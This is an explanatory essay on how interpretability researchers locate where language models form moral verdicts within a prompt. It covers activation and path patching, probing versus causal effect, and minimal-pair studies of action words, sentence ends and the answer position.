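# Where in a prompt language models form moral judgments: action words, sentence ends and the answer position

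## What it means for a verdict to form at a token position

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, and some continuations amount to moral judgments. After "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", most of the probability may fall on "wrong" and "unacceptable" and little on "right". Eight words separate "Mocking" from the answer, so information about the act has to pass from that early word to the end of the prompt. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal parts produce its output, has tools for tracing this information, and researchers have recently applied them to moral prompts. They have not yet settled where in the prompt a description of an act becomes an evaluation of it.

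Finding where a verdict forms requires a way to measure the verdict. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) paired the prompt above with a version that begins "Comforting a crying child". The two versions form a minimal pair because they have the same length, differ only in their first word and call for opposite judgments. In other pairs, up to three tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) can differ. For each version, the researchers added up the probabilities of 14 positive answer words (acceptable, justified, right, good and so on) and subtracted those of 14 negative ones. To use invented numbers, if the positive words total 0.1 after the mocking version and the negative words 0.7, the score is −0.6. The behavioural gap is the score of the better version minus that of the worse, so if the comforting version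 scores +0.5, the gap is 1.1. Across the 14 open-weight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, the median gap on moral pairs was 1.00 out of a possible 2.

This notion of a verdict is thin because it covers only the next word. Even the instruction-tuned models in that study completed raw text without the chat format, so the results show how a model finishes a sentence and may not match what a chatbot tells a user. The score also depends on a prompt that invites an evaluative word. When the phrase ends in a bare "is", the 28 answer words together get about 3% of the probability and the score is near zero, although the models still lean towards the positive words for the better version in 97% of moral pairs. Ending the phrase with "morally", the moral cue, prompts a moral completion and makes that lean visible in the score.

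### How the words reach the answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, here roughly one per word, though some models split "Mocking" in two. Each token has its place in the prompt, its token position, and at every position the model keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state (the literature also says "residual stream"). Each layer revises all the hidden states. Write h(t, l) for the hidden state at position t after l layers. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

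h(t, l + 1) = h(t, l) + A + M

where A is the combined output of the attention heads and M the output of the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information into position t from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the hidden states, so A is a function of h(1, l) up to h(t, l). The MLP block works on position t alone. It can transform what is already there, for instance by combining "mocking" with "child", but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final token, the answer position, into probabilities for the next word. The hidden states at "Mocking" or "child" therefore affect the answer only through what attention heads have copied from them.

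The sum for A stops at t because language models of this kind use causal masking, which gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions. The position of "Mocking" therefore has no access to the crying child mentioned later, and its hidden state is the same at every layer as it would be in a prompt about mocking a dictator. Any judgment that forms there can be at most a default, such as "mocking is usually unkind", and the model cannot go back and revise it. In "Stealing medicine for a dying child", another of Liga and colleagues' examples, the excuse comes after the crime, so a judgment of the whole act cannot form before the final "child".

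So the action tokens, which describe the act, have to include its object and circumstances as well as the verb. They are distinct from the edited tokens, which differ between the two versions of a pair. In the playground example, only the verb differs.

The restriction measurably hurts performance. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven popular models the same question twice in a row, so that every token in the second copy could draw on the entire question. With step-by-step reasoning off, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. On multiple-choice questions, it helped more when the options came before the question than after it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help. None of these tests involved moral judgment, but models presumably have the same difficulty with a scenario whose last clause changes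 the meaning of its first verb.

### Three accounts of the route

One possibility is direct reading, in which the model evaluates the act at the action tokens and attention heads at the answer position read the evaluation from there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this for film reviews as the "naive hypothesis", in which heads attend directly from the last token to the emotionally loaded words and map positive words to positive answers.

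Another is gathering, in which information from the action tokens first collects at a summary position and then passes to the answer position. A summary position is a token with no evaluative meaning of its own, such as a comma, a period or a repeated noun. Tigges and colleagues found this pattern in sentiment tasks and named it the summarization motif. The playground prompt has no punctuation after the act, so its candidate summary positions are "playground" and "is".

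The remaining possibility is late evaluation, in which earlier positions hold raw content (who did what to whom), attention heads carry it forward, and only the answer position turns it into a judgment. The clearest known case comes from arithmetic. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) stripped down Llama-3-8B to see how little it needs to answer "A + B + C =" in one step. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the hidden state at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there, which erased information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, they let the last position read from all the others, but the others could not read from one another. After that, the last position could no longer read from the others. The stripped model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. The model apparently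 stored no partial result A + B at the position of B for later use.

Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training is the reason. Every position is trained to predict its own next token, and may have little capacity left for computation that helps later positions. If so, the same should be true of moral text. But the same stripped model failed almost completely on "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", which the full model solves nearly every time. A moral scenario looks much more like the cookie story than the bare sum. The failure means that we can't assume the arithmetic result holds for prose, though it doesn't show that word problems rely on gathering, since the missing piece could be ordinary language comprehension in the early layers.

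### Decodable, used, computed

Much of the confusion about where verdicts form comes from treating three claims about a token position as one: that someone can decode the verdict from it, that the model uses the information there, and that the model computes the verdict there.

Decoding is the easiest to show. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to read some property off the hidden states at one position, and if the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable there. At the first word of the playground pair, this success is almost no evidence of a moral verdict, because a probe that only tells "Mocking" from "Comforting" will look like a detector of wrongness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns more generally that a probe may pick up a feature that only correlates with the target, and that later layers may never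 use what the probe finds.

Showing that a model uses information in a hidden state requires changing that state and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers most often do this by activation patching, which copies an internal activation from the run on one prompt into the run on another. They can also erase a property from the hidden state. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), found no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much the task depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for smaller features, based on experiments that split hidden states into many of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number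 of features that mattered only to the probe.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), told 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in both a sympathetic and a condemning way. In the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, a probe at the last token distinguished the two framings with 92% accuracy. But changing the framing moved the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" as its judgment by only 0.04 logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), which is indistinguishable from zero. In the instruction-tuned version, the probe's accuracy was 97% and the preference moved by 12.18 logits. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connects an already existing representation to the judgment. That seems plausible, but a pretrained model may not treat such a prompt as a yes-or-no question, in which case there was no verdict for the framing to move.

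A position can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' positions changed the count, although probes recovered little from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well from those positions, but patching them no longer had any effect. So even if a probe found no moral verdict at a comma, patching the comma might still change the model's judgment.

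A failed intervention would not settle whether a verdict forms at a token position. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a check on its method in which the researchers pushed the hidden state at the answer slot towards a different answer. The push changed none of 400 answers, and the researchers rightly drew no causal conclusion from that part of the work.

Computation is the hardest of the three to establish. A position computes a verdict if the verdict is absent from its input and present in its output. Showing that a position affects the model's behaviour is not enough to establish this. When Liga and colleagues copied the output of the first MLP block, at every position, from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one, they restored 70 to 80% of the behavioural gap. They explain that the block carries the identity of the edited word, and the rest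 of the network then treats the act as comforting instead of mocking. The result therefore doesn't show that the first layer forms the verdict. Patching also shows that an attention head's output can change the score, but Liga and colleagues say they cannot currently tell exactly what a head computes.

### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different predictions about experimental results. In the table, "swapping" means replacing a hidden state with its counterpart from the other version of the pair.

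| Account | Action tokens | Summary positions after the act | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Hidden states come to encode good or bad across differently worded acts; swapping them moves the answer until the answer position has read them | Swapping them changes little | Receives an evaluation and turns it into a word |
| Gathering | Swapping them stops mattering once the summary positions have read them | Swapping them moves the answer even with the action tokens left alone | Reads from the summary positions |
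| Late evaluation | Hidden states encode what the act is; swapping them moves the answer until the answer position has read them | Swapping them changes little | Receives content first; the verdict appears after further layers of work there |

Direct reading and late evaluation predict mostly the same results from swapping hidden states. Under both accounts, replacing the early hidden states at "Mocking" changes the answer, because the information has to start there. The accounts differ on whether the answer position receives an evaluation or a description, and swapping the whole hidden state replaces both. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to examine the hidden state's content as well as its effect, for instance by testing whether the part that changes the answer is the same for mocking, stealing and lying or different for each.

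Gathering describes where information moves but not what form it takes. The model could store either "someone mocked a crying child" or "something bad happened" at a period, and the swap would succeed in both cases. Finding a summary position in a moral prompt would therefore show how information travels, but not where the model evaluates the action.

The accounts can also be true together. In the sentiment circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced, attention heads at the last position read both the loaded words and a summary position. In factual recall, different components matter at different layers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that MLP blocks contributed most in the early layers at the tokens naming the subject, while attention contributed most in the middle layers at the last token. Later MLP blocks at the last token could then use the information attention had brought there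 to promote an answer. A model could plausibly process a moral prompt in the same way. The hidden state at "Mocking" would take on a negative tone in the first layers, the hidden state at "child" would represent the whole act a little deeper, and the model would select the answer word at the answer position.

Causal masking limits what a prompt can show about where a verdict forms. The playground prompt ends with "morally", so any evaluation that forms earlier, such as at the action tokens, forms without that cue. The periods in Liga and colleagues' main prompts end two example sentences that come before the act (such as "A flat tire on the highway is bad."), so they cannot store anything about the act. Testing whether information gathers at sentence ends requires a sentence end between the act and the answer. In some of Liga and colleagues' other prompts, a scenario such as "I smothered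 the crying baby in my arms" is its own sentence, followed by "This is morally". But these scenarios have no second version to patch from, so the researchers used them only to measure the effect of removing attention heads.

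## How activation patching measures what each position contributes

Activation patching tests whether the hidden state at one position, after one layer, carries what makes a model answer two prompts differently. Because the two versions of a minimal pair are equally long, each position in one has a counterpart in the other. For the playground pair, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the better version ("Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally"), record the score and save the hidden state at every position after every layer. Researchers call this the clean run.
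2. Run the model on the worse version ("Mocking ...") and record the score. This is the corrupt run, although nothing is wrong with the prompt.
3. Run the worse version again, but after layer l overwrite the hidden state at position t with the one saved from the clean run. Let the remaining layers work as usual and record the patched score.
4. Compute the recovery, the fraction of the behavioural gap that the patch restores.
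5. Repeat for every position and layer, and average over many pairs.

The formula for the recovery is

R(t, l) = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalise their results in the same way. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model now scores the worse version like the better one. Recovery can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the answer the wrong way, or exceed 1 if it pushes the answer too far. Recovery values are also unstable when the gap between the two versions' scores is small. Liga and colleagues leave out pairs with a gap below 0.02. At a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the score counts as a recovery of 0.5.

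If every word is one token, the playground prompt has nine positions, so a model with 32 layers needs 288 patched runs for a single pair. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with whole hidden states, as here, before moving on to individual attention heads and MLP blocks. A hidden state contains everything its position has accumulated up to that layer, while a head's output is only what that head adds in one layer.

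### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comforting version scores +0.50 and the mocking version −0.30, a gap of 0.80. At depth 0.2, a fifth of the way through the layers, patching the edited token raises the mocking version's score to +0.18, a recovery of (0.18 + 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.60. Patching the last token, "morally", at the same depth raises the score only to −0.28, a recovery of 0.025.

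At depth 0.4, patching the edited token gives only −0.10 (0.25), patching the last token gives −0.14 (0.20), and patching all the tokens between them together gives +0.14 (0.55). The table also includes the two ends of the grid and an invented value for the in-between tokens at depth 0.2.

| Patched position | Depth 0 | Depth 0.2 | Depth 0.4 | Depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited token | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
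| Tokens between, together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 1 |

The numbers in the top row fall because attention heads have already copied some of the information at "Mocking" to later positions by depth 0.4, and a patch at the verb comes too late to change those copies. The fall doesn't show that the hidden state at "Mocking" loses information. The 0.55 in the middle row could come from a summary position or from "child", where the model may just be putting together a description of the act. Only patching these tokens one at a time would show which position is responsible.

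The first and last columns are the same in every model. At depth 0, each hidden state holds only its own token, so patching the edited token turns one prompt into the other and gives full recovery. At depth 1, the model predicts the next word from the last position alone, so patching that position also gives full recovery. A finding that the verb matters early and the last token matters late is therefore uninformative unless it includes the depths at which the effect shifts between them. Positions before the edited token always show a recovery of exactly 0, because causal masking makes their hidden states identical in the two runs.

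The recoveries in a column need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as each position's share of the verdict. Patching every position at once reproduces the clean run, so the recoveries would add up to 1 if the score depended linearly on the hidden states, but the score is nonlinear. If "child" and "is" each held enough to produce the better answer, patching either one alone would recover 1, and the two recoveries would add up to 2. If the answer position needed both, patching either one alone would recover 0. In the table, the recoveries for depth 0.2 add up to 0.875, and those for depth 0.4 add up to 1.00 only by coincidence.

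### Choosing the edit and the score

Patching can only detect the effects of what differs between the two prompts. The playground prompts differ in their verb, so patching between them traces the verb's effect. If some part of the model responds to the prompt's need for a moral word, it behaves the same way in both runs, and patching won't detect it.

Patching results also depend on which word the researcher edits. Zhang and Nanda studied prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main attention heads that copy the right name to the end. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three by patching. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. In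 a moral scenario, editing the verb and editing the excuse ("for a dying child") should likewise count as separate experiments.

The choice of score can change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in a larger GPT-2 model that was completing facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 times when they measured the difference in logits between the right and the wrong answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They advise computing several scores and trust the logit difference most where the scores disagree.

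This matters for moral prompts because Liga and colleagues mainly use a difference of probabilities as their score. They also define a logarithmic version for prompts where the answer words receive little probability. Computing a grid with both scores would show whether the depths depend on which score is used.

Any score based on a difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model's output. In the invented example, if a patch disrupts the model so badly that it gives no probability to any of the 28 answer words, the score becomes 0. The formula then gives a recovery of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, although the model is no more likely to give a positive answer. Checking the positive and negative words separately exposes this problem.

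### Isolating a summary position

In a prompt such as "She mocked a crying child. This is morally", the researcher replaces the hidden state at the first period with the one from a version that says "comforted", and leaves the earlier positions unchanged. Patching one layer may not be enough, because later layers can carry information from "mocked" to the period again, so a stricter test replaces the period's hidden state at every layer.

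The reverse experiment patches the activations at the phrase and keeps those at the period unchanged. Otherwise, the new phrase would also change the activations at the period, and the result would combine the phrase's direct effect with its effect through the period. Tigges and colleagues ran both experiments on commas in stories about people who love or hate parties, and compared them with patching the phrase and its comma together.

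They also froze the attention patterns, for a reason that lies in how an attention head works. Its output at position t is

output(t) = W × [a(t, 1) v(1) + ... + a(t, t) v(t)]

where v(s) is the value, the vector that the head copies from position s, and W is a fixed matrix. The weight a(t, s) depends on how well a query vector computed at t matches a key vector computed at s. Patching a comma's whole hidden state changes its key as well as its value, so heads may stop attending to it. In that case a failed patch would say little about what the comma had stored. Freezing keeps every weight a(t, s) as it was in the unpatched run and lets only the values change.

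Freezing attention blocks a route the model may use. "Mocked" and "comforted" could make the answer position attend to different places, and an experiment with frozen attention would miss that. It makes sense to run the patch both with attention frozen and with it free to change.

Ablation can compare positions too. Tigges and colleagues removed the direction that encodes sentiment from the hidden states at every token, and then only at commas, to measure how much of the damage came from the commas. Researchers can test the answer position the same way, by mean-ablating an attention head at every token and then only at the last one. If the damage is equal, the head matters only at the last token. If ablating it everywhere does much more damage, the head also matters at earlier tokens. However, ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component does, not just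 the part that separates mocking from comforting.

None of these experiments shows whether the answer position gets information from the verb directly or through the period, because an ordinary patch at the verb affects everything downstream. Path patching can separate the two routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John and Mary, describes the method for a sender and a receiver inside the model. The researchers run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and all other attention heads frozen, and save the receiver's resulting value. They then run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one. The measured effect can't have passed through any other attention head between the sender and the receiver.

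When the verb is the sender and the heads at the answer position are the receivers, gathering predicts a small effect along the direct path and a larger one along the path through the period. Path patching can't separate direct reading from late evaluation either, since both predict a large direct effect. It is still better evidence than a picture of which words a head attends to. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that it is unclear whether strong attention reliably indicates a causal connection.

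Researchers can also test a claim about a whole set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence in a small two-layer model. They first assumed that the query of these heads depends only on the current token, read directly, which explained 48.7% of the heads' effect. The figure rose to 72.6% when they also let first-layer heads contribute what they could extract from that same token alone. They tested this by splicing two inputs, with the last token from one text and everything before it from another. A similar splice could test whether a head at the answer position depends on anything before the period.

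### Scoring every connection by position

Path patching becomes expensive when nobody knows in advance which paths matter. GPT-2 Small already has roughly 10,000 connections, or edges, between its components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and testing each one takes a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

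effect ≈ (z*(u) − z(u)) · ∇M(v)

Here z(u) is the output of u on the original prompt and z*(u) is its output on the other prompt. M is the score, and ∇M(v) is its gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the input of v changes slightly. The method multiplies the difference between the two outputs by the gradient, which it treats as constant.

The method usually gives each edge one score for the whole prompt, so it can't show where a verdict forms. It can also hide important edges, because an edge that contributes +0.3 at the period and −0.3 at the answer position gets a total of zero. To test how much this cancellation matters for the sentences about John and Mary, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with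 3.9% between lists made by the same method from different samples of the data.

Their solution scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions. They change one key, value or query of an attention head at a time, recompute the head's output and multiply the change in output by the slope. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with a later year, these circuits reproduced the model's answers about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

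*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also splits attribution by position, in five models that had to continue a repeated sequence. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution fell at the position where the model makes its prediction. We can't infer a similar split for moral scenarios from this, because there the model has to combine the parts of a story rather than repeat a pattern.

All these estimates assume a constant slope, which is their weak point. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) therefore uses a more accurate variant based on integrated gradients, which average the slope over several steps between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to account for curvature. For a claim about a few periods in a prompt, it is simpler to use the estimates to find candidates and then actually patch them.

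### Sufficient or necessary

The procedure described so far copies a hidden state from the better version into the worse one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It shows whether that state is sufficient to restore the better answer. Copying in the opposite direction, called noising, shows whether the state is necessary to keep that answer, and the two tests can give completely different results.

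If the verb and the period both carry the information about the act and the answer position needs only one of them, denoising the period alone restores the better answer. Noising it alone has no effect, because the verb still supplies the information. If the answer position needs both, denoising the period alone has no effect, but noising it breaks the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That does not necessarily follow, because the information may be at the patched position but not be enough on its own. Patching in both directions takes twice as much compute but avoids this mistake.

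Models also compensate when researchers disable certain attention heads. Backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of the disabled heads' work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3. A summary position such as a period could look unimportant for the same reason, if heads at the answer position attend to the original words instead when the period's activations are disrupted.

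Patching several positions together can show whether they carry the same information. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with prompts that ask "Is the author in the wrong?" It patches the tokens of the question, then a set of filler tokens such as newlines and punctuation, then both sets together. If the two sets duplicate each other, noising both should have a far larger effect than noising either one alone. However, nearly all of the filler tokens are in the model's response, so the design doesn't test periods inside the story.

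Joint patches can make a weak effect look concentrated. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. A joint result measures the combined effect of a group of layers or tokens and doesn't show that any one of them is important.

### Texts that don't line up

Minimal pairs are easy to align because they are written to be. In natural text, position 12 may be a comma in one scenario and a verb in another, and a patch between them mixes unrelated information. Tigges and colleagues partly avoided this with real film reviews by pairing phrases with the same number of tokens, which gave them 460 pairs. Equal length makes the emotional words more likely to fall in similar places but doesn't guarantee it. A test of punctuation would need the periods to line up.

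Researchers can also corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to its key words, which requires no second text. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a matched prompt is available. In the factual recall experiments, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from replacing words. In the sentences about John and Mary, it also disrupted the mechanism that the experiment was meant to observe, the attention heads that copy the right name. These heads normally direct 58% of their attention to that name, but with noise the two names received 26% and 21%.

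Haklay and colleagues offer a better solution for texts of different lengths. They divide each text into labelled spans and add up the edge scores within each span. For example, "war" in one text and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can define and apply the labels, and the circuits found this way were about as faithful as those based on human labels. Moral scenarios could have spans for the agent, the act, the victim, the excuse and the period that ends the sentence.

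The spans must come in the same order in every example, though, so stories that give the excuse before the act would need a separate analysis. Adding up scores within a span also lets positive and negative scores cancel again, so a period should have its own span.

### Patching a single direction

To find out whether a position holds an evaluation or just a description of the act, researchers can patch a single direction instead of the whole hidden state, for instance one that might encode wrongness across many different acts. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the patched activation is

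h(patched) = h(worse) + (p(better) − p(worse)) v

where p is the component of each activation along v. Everything else stays as it was in the worse version.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units have values x, 0 and x, and the output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

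Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The patch works perfectly, although the network never uses that direction to pass on its input, because the difference in the disconnected unit activates a unit that is normally zero.

The same thing happens in a real model. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 Small that would reverse the model's choice between two names. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the block's entire activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the hidden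 state fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

A researcher who finds a "wrongness" direction at a period should compare the effect of patching only that direction with the effect of patching the whole activation there. If patching the direction changes the moral answer much more, it may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

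## What the words describing the action carry

Liga and colleagues measured most directly what action words contribute to a moral judgment, by patching the edited tokens layer by layer in all 14 of their models. They mainly wanted to find out whether models use different components to judge morality than to judge manners or prudence, so most of their prompts have little to do with morality. Those prompts also serve as a control for claims about token positions.

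In 80 of the 227 minimal pairs, the two versions differ morally, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. In another 107, which the researchers call normative pairs, one version breaks a non-moral norm. Forgetting the tent before a camping trip is imprudent, avoiding the host when you arrive at a party is rude, hacking the hedges of a historic mansion is ugly, and trusting a surprising statistic before citing it is poor reasoning. The remaining 40 pairs are descriptive and don't involve anyone's conduct. They compare things or situations, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after severe drought.

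A language model drafted the pairs, and five people rated 242 of them without knowing each pair's category. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four of the five chose the intended version as better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard in it. The annotators also rated, from 0 to 3, how much the difference was a moral one. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and main analyses before testing any model on the pairs.

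The two main versions of each prompt start with the same two example sentences, followed by the phrase and then "is morally" or just "is". The edit can change the first verb, a function word such as "with", an object or modifier, or the purpose at the end of the phrase. Each of these four types makes up between 19% and 31% of the moral pairs, and likewise of the normative pairs.

### How long the edited words matter

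Liga and colleagues copied the hidden state at the edited tokens from the better version into the worse one, one layer at a time. This patch restored half of the behavioural gap until a relative depth of 0.21 to 0.27 in moral and normative pairs, and until 0.41 to 0.47 in descriptive pairs. In a 32-layer model, those depths are roughly layers 7 to 9 and layers 13 to 15.

So about a quarter of the way through the model, changing the verb can no longer change most of the judgment, because later positions have already read the old one. The last position typically hasn't read it yet, since patching that position doesn't restore half of the gap until past the halfway point. This delay counts against the simplest form of direct reading, in which the answer position gets its information straight from the edited word. The answer position could still read directly from the rest of the act. In the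 playground prompt, "child" is also an action token, and by then its hidden state may represent the whole act.

The edit's effect lasts longer in descriptive pairs, which is harder to interpret. Models may process conduct earlier than they process harvests, but the form of the phrases could explain the difference just as well. All 40 descriptive pairs are noun phrases built on one template. In the harvest example, the edited word, "drought", comes at the very end, so the model can use it only at "is" or "is morally". "Mocking" is followed by "a crying child at the playground", and the model has to connect these words to the verb to understand the phrase. An early verb would therefore lose its influence sooner even in a phrase that had nothing to do with conduct.

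Splitting the moral pairs by the place of the edit would test this explanation. The published depths combine all four types of edit, but the pairs and the code are public. A second test could use 58 descriptive pairs that Liga and colleagues wrote later, which follow the same four templates but describe good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. If their edited tokens also stopped mattering at a depth of about 0.25, the form of the phrase would be the better explanation. The researchers used these pairs to compare attention heads and did not report depths for them.

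### Why an early patch doesn't show a verdict

Patching an action word in the first layers amounts to replacing the word, so it would work equally well if the model evaluated the act much later. The high recovery from early patches therefore does not show that the model evaluates the act at the action words.

Liga and colleagues got strong recovery from patching the first MLP block in descriptive pairs as well as moral ones, and the same explanation applies. In checks on an earlier set of pairs, patching this block moved the score by an average of 0.316 for moral pairs, 0.300 for pairs about other norms and 0.202 for neutral pairs, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. These effects were 1.8, 1.9 and 2.7 times those of the next most influential MLP block. The first block therefore stood out most on the prompts with no norm in them, the opposite of what one would expect if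 it held a moral verdict.

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the original representation of "Mocking" remains after the patch. But the answer mostly follows the copied output of the first MLP block, so later layers apparently depend more on that block's output than on the raw token.

What an edited token can contribute beyond its own identity depends on how much of the act the prompt has described before it. The examples below all come from Liga and colleagues, the last from their earlier set.

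| Better / worse version | What the model has read of the phrase at the edit | What could form there |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting / Mocking a crying child at the playground | The verb | A default view of comforting or mocking |
| Verifying / Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | The verb | A default view, probably favourable in both cases |
| Getting through the winter without / with a cold | Everything except "a cold" | No verdict, since what the person avoids or gets is still missing |
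| Lying to save innocent lives / your public face | By the last edited word, the whole phrase | A verdict on the whole act |

In the statistics example, "trusting" is usually a compliment, so a default judgment formed at that word would be wrong. The model can tell that the act is careless only after reading what the person trusts and when. Patching the verb in the first layers would still restore the better answer, because it turns trusting into verifying. The winter example is clearer. Neither "with" nor "without" is good or bad, so a successful patch at either word can't be evidence that the model stores an evaluation there.

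When the edit comes last, as in the example about lying, causal masking doesn't prevent the hidden state at "face" from drawing on both the lie and its motive, so a verdict could form there. The state could also hold only a description, such as "lying out of vanity", with the evaluation happening at later positions. Distinguishing these possibilities would require patching the end of the phrase along a single good-or-bad direction, before the answer position attends to it.

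Some words seem to carry a default moral tone. When Liga and colleagues gave models single words from the phrases, each followed by "is", the models responded more negatively to words from the better versions of moral pairs than to those from normative pairs. These better versions often name a harm that circumstances excuse, as in stealing medicine for a dying child. But the researchers measured the response in the prediction at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the negative tone forms at "stealing".

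*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses a design that could help separate these possibilities. It patches the keywords of an instruction, the last token of the prompt, and a set of control tokens that are the same in both prompts. At each layer it counts how often the patch flips the model's answer, then looks for the layer where the flip rate changes abruptly. Counting flips would help interpret the moral results, because a recovery of one half could mean that half of the judgments reverse or that all of them move halfway.

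Control tokens would need to be chosen carefully in a moral prompt. "Child" is the same word whether someone mocks or comforts the child, but its hidden state can differ because it comes after the verb. If patching "child" flips the judgment, the cause could therefore be information about the act that has collected there, rather than the patching artefacts the control is supposed to detect. Words before the verb don't have this problem, but their hidden states are the same in both prompts, so patching them changes nothing.

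### The seatbelt twins

In another set of prompts, the judgment can depend on a word that comes after the edit. Liga and colleagues wrote what they call twins, each made up of two minimal pairs that have the same scenario, verb and edit and differ only in who bears the consequences. In one twin, the moral pair contains the phrase "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt", while in the prudential pair the driver neglects "your own seatbelt". Each pair also includes a version with better conduct, so the change from "your child's" to "your own" is separate from the change that makes the conduct better or worse.

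Suppose the better version replaces "without" with "after". The edited word then comes before "child's" and "own", and its hidden state is identical in both members at every layer. Patching it would insert the same vector into both prompts. If the model judges the two members differently, the difference must arise at "child's" or later.

The models often judge the two members of a twin differently. On the 23 twins that passed a check by three language models, the behavioural gap was larger for the moral member in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt form, and smaller in none. In those 11, the models treated neglecting someone else's safety as worse, relative to the better version, than neglecting one's own.

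Information about who bears the risk is also still present at the end of the prompt. The researchers trained a classifier on the main pairs to tell moral from normative phrases, using the hidden state at the last position. Without further training, it gave the moral member the higher score in about 90% of the 35 twins. The classifier probably had not just learned which topics are typical of moral pairs, since both members are about seatbelts. The result does not show whether the hidden state represents "a child is at risk" or "this is a moral matter".

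Separate evidence suggests that much of what models represent while reading a dilemma concerns the situation. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts, with automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In variations on the trolley problem, where one can save five people by sacrificing one, some of the highest-ranked descriptions matched the mechanism that diverts the trolley.

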